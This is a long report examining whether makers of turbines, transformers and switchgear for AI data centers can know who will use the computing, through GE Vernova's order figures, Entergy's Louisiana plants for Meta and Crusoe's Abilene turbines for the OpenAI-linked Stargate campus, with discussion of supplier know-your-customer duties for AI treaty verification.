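# Utilities, contractors and developers as buyers of power equipment for AI data centers: can suppliers tell who will use the computing?

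## Who buys the power equipment for an AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. A single large site can draw as much electricity as a small city (Artvoice, 2026). The power comes from the grid, from a plant on or near the site, or from both. In each case, somebody has to order heavy electrical equipment, often years ahead.

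The buyer of record for an AI data center's power equipment (the company named as purchaser in the manufacturer's contract) may be an electric utility, a construction firm or a property company. The compute user (the company that decides what runs on the chips) may get involved much later and may never deal with the manufacturer. If a government asked equipment makers for their customers' names to find out who is building large AI systems, the answers might be accurate but include no AI company.

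### What the equipment does

A gas turbine burns natural gas to spin a generator. Heavy-duty turbines are the large machines used in ordinary power stations. Aeroderivative turbines, derived from aircraft engines, are smaller and quicker to install. Scott Strazik, chief executive of the American manufacturer GE Vernova, told investors in July 2026 that an aeroderivative might take six months to bring into service, whereas a heavy-duty unit could need another 18 months on site after it leaves the factory. GE Vernova (2026) reported that some customers therefore buy both and run the small turbines until the large ones are ready. Engine generators use piston engines instead of turbines. Each produces far less power than a heavy-duty turbine, so a site that relies on them for its main supply installs them in rows. Many data centers also keep some as backup.

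Transformers change the voltage. Electricity travels long distances at high voltage and computers use it at low voltage, so a large campus needs big transformers where the transmission line arrives and smaller ones nearer the chips. Switchgear consists of circuit breakers, switches and protective devices that direct current to the right circuits and cut off a circuit when there is a fault. A site with its own power plant also needs transformers and switchgear to connect the plant to the buildings and often to the grid.

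Where equipment is installed affects who buys it. GE Vernova's data center business has traditionally been in substation equipment, the transformers and switchgear outside the building. GE Vernova (2026) told investors in April that this equipment still made up most of its data center orders in the first quarter. A substation can belong to the utility, to the site owner or partly to each. Equipment inside the building is more likely to come through whoever fits the building out.

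### The chain of contracts

In the longest chain, a manufacturer sells a turbine to a packager, which combines turbines or engines with a generator, controls and an enclosure into a single unit. The packager sells the unit to an engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contractor, which designs a plant, buys its equipment and builds it for an owner. In this chain the owner is a developer, which secures land and power, builds a data center and leases it to a cloud tenant. The cloud tenant installs chips and sells computing to customers, including the AI company that is the compute user. Five contracts separate the AI company from the manufacturer, or six if a utility owns the power plant and sells electricity to the developer.

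Equipment suppliers may not learn who will use the computing, even if nobody conceals it. A turbine contract must specify output, fuel, price, delivery date and warranty, while a lease must specify rent, space and megawatts. Each party needs to know that its own customer can pay, but usually needs to know little about that customer's customers. Confidentiality terms can also keep a tenant's name from the builders, and a developer may sign through a special-purpose company, which is created to hold a single project and whose name need not reveal its owner.

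Four different companies may each be called "the data center": the building's owner, its operator, the tenant that installs the chips, and the company that uses the computing. Press reports often name only one of them, leaving readers to assume who the others are.

Real projects skip layers or combine them. A technology company may buy land, commission a plant and run its own models on the site, making it the buyer, owner, operator and compute user. A utility may order turbines directly and hire a contractor only to install them. The chain is fairly short in one very large recent purchase, GE Vernova's contract with SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, to equip a power plant and data center project in Ohio. Strazik said in December 2026 that the contract covers slightly less than 8 gigawatts at one site, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les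 250 milliards* (2026). MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026) identifies Kiewit as the EPC contractor. GE Vernova therefore knows the buyer, the builder, the place and the purpose, but these facts don't establish whose models will run there.

### Paying for a place in the queue

Gas turbines are so scarce that customers pay for factory capacity, through slot reservations, before they are ready to order a machine. Artvoice describes the payments as deposits that secure a delivery slot before the customer converts to a full order. GE Vernova counts firm orders and reservations together as "gigawatts under contract", and during late 2025 and early 2026 the reservations grew faster than the orders. The figures below come from GE Vernova's results calls in January (GE Vernova, 2026), April and July.

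| End of | Firm orders (GW) | Slot reservations (GW) | Under contract (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 33 | 29 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |

In mid-2026, reservations made up more than half of the capacity that customers had under contract. Strazik expected the balance to shift back toward firm orders by the end of the year.

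When a reservation becomes an order, GE Vernova must know roughly where the plant will stand and who will build it. Strazik said in July that the company does not enter a project in its order book without a firm path to the schedule, including the gas pipelines and the EPC contractors. He did not mention tenants. He was explaining what delays delivery, so he may not have listed everything GE Vernova asks about, but the omission makes commercial sense. A missing pipeline can leave a turbine idle for years, whereas a developer that has not yet signed a tenant can still pay for the turbine and take delivery.

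Long lead times make it even harder for suppliers to know early who will use the computing. By July GE Vernova had agreements that reached into 2031, and Strazik expected some heavy-duty turbines shipped in 2030 and 2031 to enter service only in 2032 and 2033. In December he spoke of selling slots for 2032. A developer that reserves a turbine that far ahead may have no tenant, and the company that eventually uses the computing may not yet exist. The buyer can also change through assignment, the transfer of a purchase contract or rights under it to another company, if the contract permits it. When factories are full, a place in the queue has value to other companies.

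Plans for a data center can also change while the equipment contract stays in place. Reuters reported that SoftBank recorded a $3.7 billion charge in November 2026 after revising its procurement plans for data center projects, including the Ohio site. Strazik said nothing changed for GE Vernova in the near term. MarketBeat reported that the company had already collected more than half of the contract's value and did not expect shipments to pick up materially until 2028 and 2029. The buyer's name in the sales record would have been the same before and after the revision, whatever happened to the computing plans.

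### GE Vernova's customers, by its own count

GE Vernova is one of the few manufacturers that describe their customers in public with any precision. In July 2026, the company said that its gas turbine business had approximately 100 customers in 26 countries. About 80% were "traditional customers", typically utilities, and 20% were "for data centers".

These percentages cover all 116 gigawatts in the last row of the table above, including reservations. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, described the whole amount as backlog, although only 53 gigawatts were firm orders in GE Vernova's own breakdown. The percentages are worldwide and exclude transformers and switchgear, which GE Vernova sells through a separate division called Electrification.

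The 80% in the July sentence is probably a share of gigawatts, although the sentence alone could mean that 80 of the 100 customers are traditional ones. The sentence begins from total gigawatts, and in April GE Vernova had said that about 80% of its gigawatts under contract were with traditional customers and the remaining 20% were "explicitly supporting data centers". On this reading, the data center share would be about 23 gigawatts at the end of June.

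The figures changed little in the third quarter. Orders and reservations together reached 122 gigawatts, Zonebourse reported in October in *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). There were still about 100 buyers, now in 25 countries, and 20% of them were data center operators, according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд на фоне роста продаж* (2026), in which the Russian trade site ServerNews relayed Datacenter Dynamics. This retelling turns the percentage into a share of buyers, and equipment "for data centers" into equipment bought by their operators. The second change matters more, because a company that buys equipment for a data center may never operate one.

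The split is a poor guide to who will do the computing, partly because the April wording defines the 80% by the type of customer and the 20% by the purpose of the purchase. A utility that orders turbines because a data center is coming to its territory fits both groups, and GE Vernova has not explained where it counts such an order. If it goes by the buyer, the order is counted in the 80% and its link to a data center doesn't show.

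There are probably many orders like that. Reuters reported in December that demand from data centers and industrial customers has prompted utilities to buy gas turbines and grid equipment. The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment* describes utilities clamoring for the transformers and switchgear that connect data centers to the grid. GE Vernova's finance chief, Ken Parks, likewise attributed the growth in Electrification orders to demand for grid equipment, "partially to support data center development". It seems safest to treat the 20% as a minimum for the turbine capacity that will serve data centers. The true figure is unknown, and it may be impossible to determine exactly for a utility's plant, since the plant feeds a grid that supplies both the data center and everyone else.

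A customer in the 20% data center share may be a developer that will lease the building to a cloud company, or an investor such as SoftBank. If GE Vernova counts the Ohio contract in that share, that one purchase accounts for about a third of it. A regulator with the full customer list would then know who bought a very large block of AI-related turbine capacity, but would still have to ask SoftBank who was going to use it.

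### When technology companies buy for themselves

Even so, equipment makers often deal with the companies behind AI, especially when selling transformers and switchgear. GE Vernova said on its January 2026 earnings call, reposted by Climateer Investing (2026), that customers had signed over $2 billion of Electrification orders directly for data centers in 2025, more than triple the amount for 2024. It named hyperscalers (the largest builders of data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta) among the sources of demand for this equipment.

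Data centers accounted for about $2.4 billion of orders at GE Vernova's Electrification division in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and for another $2.7 billion in the second. The two sums made up well over a third of the division's orders for the half year. GE Vernova did not divide them between hyperscalers and developers, so it is unclear from them how much the technology companies bought in their own names. Hyperscalers did buy some equipment directly. In July Strazik said GE Vernova would deliver a prototype solid-state transformer, a compact type that relies on power electronics, to its first hyperscaler customer later in the year. ServerNews reported that by October one unnamed hyperscaler had signed the first agreement for a new medium-voltage backup power system and another had ordered an outdoor solid-state transformer. AI developers buy power equipment too.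 Anthropic, for example, has bought generators.

GE Vernova knows who the hyperscalers in these announcements are, even though the public does not, and manufacturers generally know more than they disclose on earnings calls. One order from the first quarter combined gas turbines, substation equipment and a control system that matches GE Vernova's machines to the electrical load inside the data center. To build such a system, engineers must learn a lot about how the site will use power, but they can do so without being told whose software causes the load.

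When a hyperscaler buys power equipment directly, the chain between the supplier and the compute user is much shorter, but the supplier can tell who that user is only in some cases. Meta may buy equipment for a site where it trains its own models, and then the buyer of record and the compute user are the same. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent computing to other companies. In that case, the hyperscaler is the cloud company and the compute user is one of its customers.

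Two features of the turbine trade still favor asking the manufacturers. They have few customers, and a duty to investigate 100 buyers, most of them established companies, would require much less work than a bank does. They also deal with those customers for years after the sale. About half of GE Vernova's $176 billion backlog in July was for services, and its largest turbines have a major overhaul every four years if they run continuously. A manufacturer that did not know the compute user at the time of sale would therefore have later chances to ask. But it would be asking the owner of the power plant, who may not know either. Other equipment also sells in much larger numbers. GE Vernova shipped 29 gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026, compared with roughly 9,000 units of a single type of switchgear during 2025. Strazik also said he found it hard to judge how much generating capacity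 the makers of much smaller machines could add.

### Why anyone wants the compute user's name

Most proposals to govern advanced AI place obligations on whoever trains or runs the models. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an agreement under which certain high-risk training runs need advance approval from an independent safety auditor. Neither the landlord of a data center nor the utility that powers it can apply for that approval. To enforce such a rule, an authority has to know which company it applies to and that no one is training models at a site the authority doesn't know about.

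The interest in purchasing records comes from experience with nuclear weapons. Baker recounts that an early system of international nuclear inspection concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. He lists procurement monitoring among the methods for looking beyond declared sites. It means watching what a state or company buys for signs of what it is building. Power equipment is an obvious candidate for such monitoring in AI because data centers cannot run without it.

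*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what large groups of AI chips are doing: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure quantities such as power draw, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. It also allows for less robust mechanisms as supplements, such as satellite images and open-source information. Suppliers' records are not one of the six and would be at most a supplement, though an intelligence agency could use them.

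*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into 34 categories, none of which is for suppliers of power equipment. The closest are monitoring of power consumption, which appears in five of the proposals, and customer checks by companies that provide computing, which appear in two. The paper mentions sales records as one way to locate facilities, but does not suggest that sellers should have to collect or report them.

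There is a reasonable case for this neglect. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines and memory that go into them, so Koopmanschap and Barten think it feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Epoch AI, a research organization, has already used public information to trace most existing chips to an owner. A transformer is much weaker evidence of an AI data center, since a steelworks needs one too. Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Purchases of power equipment are unlikely to fill that gap, because a site of a few megawatts buys much the same equipment as an ordinary factory. If suppliers can add anything, it is more likely to be about large sites, where satellite images show the building and cooling plant but not the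 tenant.

The legal instrument for finding out who will use the computing would be a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which requires a company to establish who its customer is and what the purchase is for, before or during the business relationship. Banks are a familiar example of companies with this duty. In its simple form, the duty covers only the direct customer. A turbine maker selling to a utility would comply by verifying that the utility exists and noting that the turbines are for a power station. A look-through duty also covers those for whom the customer acts or to whom it resells. The turbine maker would then have to ask whom the power station will serve, and perhaps who the data center tenant's customers are, and it would depend on companies with which it has no contract for the answers.

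This literature mentions no law that imposes either form of the duty on makers of power equipment in order to identify the compute user. This is only weak evidence that no such law exists. Koopmanschap and Barten classify treaty proposals and set legal questions aside, so a national statute may impose such a duty and not appear in their tables. Banks, drug manufacturers and sellers of advanced chips do have duties of this general kind, and all of them have had to deal with customers who buy or act for someone else.

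## A utility as buyer: Entergy's gas plants for Meta in Louisiana

Entergy Louisiana, an electric utility with about 1.1 million customers, is building three gas-fired power plants to serve a data center campus called Hyperion. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is developing the campus in Richland Parish, in the rural northeast of the state. Entergy owns the plants and sells the electricity. It needed permission from the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the elected body that regulates the state's utilities. Unlike most purchases of power equipment, this one therefore left a public record of what Entergy told people and when.

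### When Meta's name came out

Laidley LLC, the special-purpose company that signed the electricity contract, was formed in Delaware on March 15, 2024, according to *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller 2026). Susan Stevens Miller, a lawyer at the environmental law organization Earthjustice, represents two groups that oppose the plants: the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

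On October 30, 2024, Entergy asked the commission in docket U-37425 to approve power plants and transmission lines for "a significant customer project in North Louisiana". Entergy Louisiana (2025) used a similar phrase in a later motion, "a significant data center customer". Executives told investors about the application on October 31 and referred only to "the new customer", according to Entergy's *ETR Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024). The public learned the customer's name in December 2024, when Meta announced a $10 billion investment at the site.

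The commission probably knew earlier, because Phillip May, Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, had identified Meta Platforms, Inc. as Laidley's parent in his written testimony. An administrative law judge hearing evidence for the commission mentioned this in a footnote, reproduced in the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* of April 2025. The judge noted that Entergy had never filed an updated version of the testimony and assumed that the parent's name was now public because other filings mentioned it. The name seems to have been confidential in the original version.

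The same footnote shows how easy it is to get a company's name wrong. The opposing groups had asked the judge to bring "Meta Platforms, LLC" into the case, but the registration documents they attached apparently listed no such company. Miller's motion nine months later uses the same name in its title.

Entergy had to start buying before any of this was public. May testified that, to meet the customer's timeline, Entergy had to begin engineering work and start buying long-lead materials in 2024. Turbines are among the slowest items to obtain, so Entergy had probably reserved or ordered them by the end of that year, though the judge's summary of his testimony gives no date for a turbine contract. If so, the manufacturer may have sold them while Entergy was still keeping Meta's name out of its public filings.

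The commission approved the project on August 20, 2025, by four votes to one. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) describes three plants of 754 megawatts each, 2,262 in all, at a cost of $3.2 billion. Entergy had not held the competitive bidding that the commission normally requires. "To get Meta and meet their timelines, we needed to move fast," Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, told the commissioners. Two of the plants will stand in Richland Parish and should start up in late 2028. The third, due by the end of 2029, will be at Entergy's existing Waterford site in St. Charles Parish, near the other end of the state, according to Gas Processing News' *Entergy to build gas plants for Meta's AI data center*. (S&P Global put it north of Baton Rouge, but a witness for the Sierra Club also gives the Waterford site.)

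### The missing manufacturer

The public record shows who wants the electricity but not who makes the turbines. Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana Breaks Ground on New, State-of-the-Art Generation Facilities*, a state agency's announcement about the two Richland Parish plants, names Meta but not a turbine maker or an EPC contractor. Burgess (2026), an energy consultant who testified for the opposing groups about a later set of plants, refers to the general terms of a fixed-price EPC contract without naming the contractor.

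It is therefore unclear whether the buyer of record is Entergy or its contractor. In an earlier project in Texas, the manufacturer worked closely with both. Entergy announced in 2023 that a consortium would build a power station for its Texas subsidiary, and the head of Mitsubishi Power Americas, a turbine maker, called the construction firms TIC and Sargent & Lundy "our EPC partners". A manufacturer in that position would certainly know the utility but might not know which of the utility's customers prompted the order. The Texas project does not show who supplies the Louisiana plants.

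The manufacturer of the Louisiana turbines might have guessed that they were for a very large new customer, even if no one said so. Entergy would have had to tell it the number of turbines, the sites and the delivery dates, which would have shown an urgent order for about 1,500 megawatts in a rural parish. From December 2024, the manufacturer could have read in the news that the customer was Meta, though its own contract may still have named only Entergy or the contractor.

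### Laidley and its owners

Entergy's electricity contract with Laidley runs for 15 years and can be extended up to three times, by five years each. Laidley must pay a minimum monthly charge, which Entergy says will cover the yearly cost of the new plants for as long as the contract runs. It also pays up front for transmission equipment that only the data center needs. Laidley has no apparent income, according to Miller, so Entergy obtained a guaranty that Meta would pay, up to a cap, if Laidley didn't.

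Meta announced a new financing arrangement on October 21, 2025, two months after the commission's vote. It formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to pay for and run the campus. Miller reconstructs the details from a *Wall Street Journal* article and a credit rating report:

- Blue Owl invested about $3 billion for 80% of the data center. Meta kept 20% in return for the $1.3 billion it had already spent.
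- A new company, Beignet Investor LLC, borrowed $27 billion for the project and replaced Meta as Laidley's parent.
- Meta rents the data center through a series of four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033.
- If Meta leaves, Beignet sells the data center, repays its bondholders and then pays Blue Owl. Meta makes up any shortfall.

Laidley remained the only company bound by the electricity contract, which it had signed as Meta's subsidiary.

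Miller accuses Meta of concealing the plan while the commission was examining the old arrangement, and Entergy of failing to report the change once it was public. She also says Meta's guaranty may no longer be enforceable because Meta is no longer the parent. Her most striking evidence is that Beignet registered in Delaware on August 20, 2025, the day of the vote. Meta and Blue Owl had very likely been preparing the deal for some time by then, since a $27 billion deal takes time to arrange. The date does not show that Entergy knew, and Miller says it is unclear when Entergy found out. Her argument about the guaranty depends on the document's wording, but a company that guarantees a subsidiary's debts ordinarily remains bound after selling the subsidiary.

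Entergy maintains that Meta pays its full cost of service and that other customers will benefit. Hand told the commissioners that the settlement reduced the risk to other customers without removing it. The commission's consultants said the minimum payments would cover the whole cost of the three generators during the contract. They also said they had failed to get Meta to accept a termination fee covering the full cost of the project. The commissioners approved the settlement on those terms, but nobody had put the Blue Owl arrangement before them.

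It is hard to tell who owns Laidley now. Miller writes in one place that Beignet holds an 80% stake alongside Meta's 20%, and in another that Beignet is the joint venture in which Meta and the 80% owner hold their stakes. Earthjustice's *Louisiana Regulators Asked to Investigate Shady Meta Financing Deal* gives the second version. In July 2026 Burgess, testifying for the same two groups, called Meta Laidley's "ultimate parent", which is hard to reconcile with either version. These groups have studied the arrangement more closely than almost any other outsider, so a turbine maker's compliance department would be unlikely to get a clearer answer from public documents.

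For a regulator interested in AI, though, the change of ownership made little difference, because Meta was going to use the data center before the deal and is its tenant afterward. If Meta leaves in 2033, Laidley could keep the same owners and go on buying electricity from the same plants under the same contract, while a different company runs its models in the building. Anyone tracking Laidley's owners would have noticed the 2025 deal but could miss that change of tenant.

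The settlement requires Entergy to tell the commission about any material modification to the electricity contract. Miller argues that the new financing counts as one, but Beignet could have become Laidley's parent without any change to the contract. Requiring Entergy to report who occupies the building would avoid this dispute.

### Seven more plants and a second company

Entergy filed a second application on March 25, 2026, for seven more plants. In a public notice, Entergy Louisiana described the beneficiary as "a new customer proposing to site a facility in northeast Louisiana". Meta and Entergy announced their agreement two days later (Blum, 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*).

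The new customer, Evest LLC, is a separate legal entity but a wholly owned Meta subsidiary, and it plans a data center next to Laidley's. Evest's contract runs for 20 years, though Blum gives 15, the length of Laidley's. Someone who searched Entergy's contracts by company name would find two seemingly unrelated customers on neighboring sites and would have to discover separately that Meta was behind both.

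Burgess puts the seven plants at about 5.3 gigawatts and $12.9 billion. Four would be in Richland Parish and three in Pointe Coupee Parish, and they would start operating between March 2030 and June 2031. Each would have one gas turbine and one steam turbine. If installation takes 18 months, as it can for a heavy-duty turbine, the first machines would have to ship by about autumn 2028. Manufacturers have sold their production capacity far ahead, so Entergy has probably already reserved or ordered at least some of these turbines without waiting for the commission's decision.

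In April 2026 the commissioners voted 4-1 to decide on the application within eight months. They also skipped the judge's usual recommendation, according to WWNO's *Advocates cite lack of transparency, rising costs as regulators fast-track second Meta* (2026). *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas* (Hawkins, 2026) reported at the start of December that the vote was due on December 16 and that opponents had asked a court to stop it.

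### What each party could know

The table follows the customer's identity through both applications. The entries for the turbine maker are inferences, because its contract is not public.

| Date | Turbine maker | Entergy | Commission | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 30, 2024 | A utility's technical needs, if talks had begun | Laidley and Meta | No application yet | No application yet |
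| October 30, 2024 | The same, perhaps with a guess at the purpose | Laidley and Meta | Probably Meta, from confidential testimony | "A significant customer" |
| December 2024 | Meta, from the news | Laidley and Meta | Meta | Meta |
| August 20, 2025 | No reason to know of Beignet | Knowledge of Beignet disputed | Meta's guaranty, but not the new financing | Meta and Laidley |
| October 21, 2025 | Blue Owl's role, from the news | Blue Owl's role, at the latest | Blue Owl's role, from the news | Blue Owl's role |
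| March 25, 2026 | A utility's technical needs, if talks had begun | Evest and Meta | Evest and Meta | "A new customer", then Meta two days later |

In both cases, only Entergy knew from the beginning who would likely use the computing. It had to know because it was about to commit billions of dollars based on one customer's promise to pay. A turbine maker selling to Entergy doesn't take that risk, because Entergy can pay even if Meta never runs the data center.

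Entergy knew much less about what Meta would do with the electricity. When opponents asked for studies supporting Laidley's need for a particular amount of power, Entergy produced none. It referred several questions about the project's benefits to Meta. The opponents then asked the judge to make Laidley and Meta parties to the case. Entergy replied that the commission had no jurisdiction over them because neither was a utility. The judge refused the request in April 2025, partly because wanting more information did not justify forcing a company to join, and the opponents admitted they had not tried subpoenas.

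In the second case, a judge did recommend subpoenas for information about jobs and power demand. The commissioners voted three to one in August 2026 to reject the recommendation, according to *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key* (McEwen, 2026).

In *Direct Testimony of Devi Glick*, prepared for the Sierra Club, Glick (2025) found that neither Entergy nor Meta had supplied the data center's expected hourly pattern of demand or explained what would drive its consumption. This information would have been relevant to AI oversight as well as to electricity bills. The hourly pattern might help show whether a site was training models or answering users' requests, but it could not identify the model or show whether Meta was using all the computing itself or renting some of it out.

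### Secrecy and company registers

Much of the secrecy in this case was temporary and ordinary. Companies like to choose when to announce a project, and a utility that reveals a customer's plans too early may lose the customer. On an earnings call in February 2025, Entergy (2025) spoke freely about Meta but declined to identify another large customer, this one in Mississippi, that had just signed an electricity contract. Entergy explained that the customer had not announced its project. A turbine supplier that asked Entergy about the Mississippi load that month might have received the same answer.

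Nondisclosure agreements turn this preference into an obligation. A company looking for a site can ask local officials to sign one before it tells them who it is. The officials can then negotiate over land, water and taxes but can't tell residents which company is involved. Developers also give projects code names to keep the company's name out of permit applications and meeting agendas. A name such as Laidley or Evest has much the same effect, and it stays on the contracts after the announcement.

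Other information stayed secret much longer than Meta's name. Glick and Burgess had to black out the data center's maximum demand in the public versions of their testimony, because Entergy had designated such figures as highly sensitive or for lawyers' eyes only. The commission and the lawyers on the case could still see many of these figures. A government that wanted the compute user's name could likewise require a utility to report it in confidence.

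Company registers would have helped very little. Delaware's register shows when a company was formed, which is how Miller discovered the coincidence with the vote, but an LLC there does not have to list its owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, a federal law of 2021, required many companies to report the people who owned or controlled them to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, including Delaware companies such as Laidley and Beignet. Laidley had probably been exempt from the start, because the law did not apply to wholly owned subsidiaries of publicly traded companies. A turbine maker could not have consulted FinCEN's register anyway, because it was meant for law enforcement and, with the customer's consent, banks.

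Even a complete ownership register would not have to show who uses the computing, which is what an AI regulator wants to know. An entry for Beignet might lead to the people who control Blue Owl's funds, but it would not have to mention Meta, the tenant.

### One grid, many customers

Entergy, Meta and their opponents all speak of "the plants for Meta", as this section has so far. Entergy is building the plants because of Meta, but their electricity will go into a supply shared by every customer on the grid. The Waterford plant will run far from Hyperion, and nobody will be able to tell whether a particular megawatt-hour from it reached Meta's chips.

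Entergy's legal arguments reflect this. It told the judge that a customer could not be forced into the case for benefiting from its investments, because all 1.1 million of Entergy's customers arguably benefit from them. It classifies the seven later plants as "system resources" and has therefore asked to recover their fuel costs through a charge that all its customers pay, including Evest. If a turbine maker had asked Entergy in 2024 who the end user was, Entergy could truthfully have answered "our customers in Louisiana".

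The plants' output also doesn't exactly match the data center's demand. S&P Global reported that Meta might need 2.2 gigawatts, slightly less than the combined output of the first three plants. Glick, who had access to the confidential figures, found that the load had grown since the application and exceeded what the three plants could produce. Entergy would have to fill the gap from its existing plants, from other companies' plants or by building more. Even if the totals had matched, the data center runs around the clock and would need power from elsewhere whenever one of the plants was down for repairs.

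Glick also found that Entergy had already postponed closing at least one old generating unit to serve the data center and other growing demand. That decision may have required no new turbine, and an old plant can supply a large AI site for years without appearing in a manufacturer's recent sales.

Cottonwood, a power plant that Entergy proposed to buy in 2026, is an even harder case. After a newspaper connected the purchase with Meta, Entergy replied in June: "No single customer is driving this acquisition." The statement covers only Cottonwood, not the ten plants that Entergy has proposed to build in connection with Meta's data centers. To support its statement, Entergy cited its 2023 plan, begun in 2021. Before Meta had announced anything, that plan forecast a capacity shortage from 2027. Entergy has an interest in this account, because the commission is more likely to let it charge all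 its customers for a plant that all of them need. But Glick, working for an opponent, also noted that Entergy had projected a shortage without the data center.

Entergy's explanation for the purchase may well be right, but Cottonwood could still help supply Meta. Louisiana's large industrial electricity users estimated that the first data center alone would raise Entergy's needs in the state by roughly 30%. Once connected, a customer that large uses some of whatever the network produces. If a look-through duty required sellers of plants or turbines to list every AI company the equipment might serve, they would have to list Meta for nearly every generator Entergy buys, and the lists would not distinguish plants built for Meta from the rest.

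The equipment closest to the data center is easier to attribute. Glick describes substations and other facilities that Entergy is building expressly for Laidley's load, at the point where Laidley receives its power, and that Laidley pays for. Entergy's second application includes nine switching stations that Evest would pay for on similar terms. A supplier of transformers or switchgear for one of these stations could learn from the specification that a single customer will use them, but it would still need Entergy to explain who was behind Laidley or Evest.

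## A developer as buyer: Crusoe's turbines and the Abilene campus

The Louisiana filings eventually named Meta but not the company that made Entergy's turbines. In Abilene, Texas, state permit files list the turbines by make and model, but the official summaries of the permit applications mention no tenant. The buyer was Crusoe, a developer that started in cryptocurrency mining and now builds data centers for AI companies. Its Abilene campus is the flagship of Stargate, a data center program that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs with SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle.

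Crusoe ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025. All are LM2500XPRESS aeroderivative turbines, which produce about 34 megawatts each and leave the factory almost fully assembled. GE Vernova (2025) announced the 29 units on July 22, 2025, as equipment for "Crusoe AI data centers", without naming a site or tenant. In the same announcement, Crusoe's president, Cully Cavness, said the equipment would serve power plants "across Crusoe's growing datacenter development portfolio", which suggests more than one site.

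### How many of the 29 went to Abilene

The 29 turbines, at 34 megawatts each, total 986 megawatts. In its profile *Stargate Abilene*, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, notes that Crusoe has not said where they will go but suggests that "most or all" of them could be for Abilene. Its reason is that the 29 turbines, plus some from another manufacturer, total roughly the 1.2 gigawatts that Crusoe planned for the campus.

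The permit records confirm only five GE turbines. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), a set of forms sent to the state on Crusoe's behalf, lists ten turbines at the site, which the state calls the Longhorn Data Center. Five are GE LM2500s and five are Titan 350s from Solar Turbines, which belongs to Caterpillar. The *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, also lists five GE turbines, of 34.1 megawatts each. Together the ten machines produce 360.5 megawatts. Cleanview also reports five GE units on the site and concludes from satellite images that Crusoe finished the plant in January 2026.

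The campus also draws on the Texas grid, so Cleanview's total is weaker evidence than it would be if the campus had to generate all its own power. Crusoe describes the turbines as ultimately a backup. But Chris Dolan, its chief data center officer, said in September 2026 that the plant currently supplements a limited utility supply while the company waits for more grid capacity, according to Saxena (2026), in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*. Whether they are a backup or a supplement, Crusoe can serve a 1.2-gigawatt campus with far less than 1.2 gigawatts of turbines.

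The other 24 could still end up in Abilene. Crusoe has applied to install 41 more turbines there, and the application was still pending when Floodlight published *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* in July 2026. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists the proposed turbines at 1,398 megawatts in total, or 34.1 megawatts each, the same as the GE turbines already on the site. It gives the equipment as "LM2500/ Aero DT35", so some of the 41 may be a different product that Crusoe would buy from another supplier. The public record places five of the 29 turbines in Abilene and does not show where the rest are or will be, though GE Vernova presumably knows where it has delivered turbines.

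### From GE Vernova to OpenAI

Crusoe built the data center on the Clean Campus of Lancium, an energy technology company. To pay for it, Crusoe formed a $15 billion joint venture with Primary Digital Infrastructure and Blue Owl, according to the research company Sacra. Oracle leases the data center and operates the cloud equipment, and OpenAI uses the computing through Oracle. At least three contracts therefore separate OpenAI from GE Vernova: the turbine order, the lease and the cloud agreement.

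The power plant has a separate owner. Abilene DC 1, LLC held the permit until June 24, 2025, when it passed to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. Crusoe placed its second turbine order the same month. On the transfer form, the old and new permit holders are apparently listed as unaffiliated, but the association's general counsel used a Crusoe email address. Global Energy Monitor, which traces power plants to their parent companies, lists the association as its own parent. A turbine maker's compliance department using that database would have traced the plant only to the association, which is one step from Crusoe and three from OpenAI.

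The permit transfer means that the buyer of record and the registered owner of the plant can be different companies within months of an order, even when the same people run both. It doesn't show that Crusoe assigned its contract with GE Vernova, and that contract may still name Crusoe as the buyer.

### What was public at the time of each order

Crusoe had announced a 200-megawatt data center at Lancium's campus before it ordered any of these turbines, and EnergyCapital reported that the project was for AI. Construction began in the summer of 2024. Omaira Garcia, who lives next door, told Floodlight that she learned of OpenAI's plans only after the work had started.

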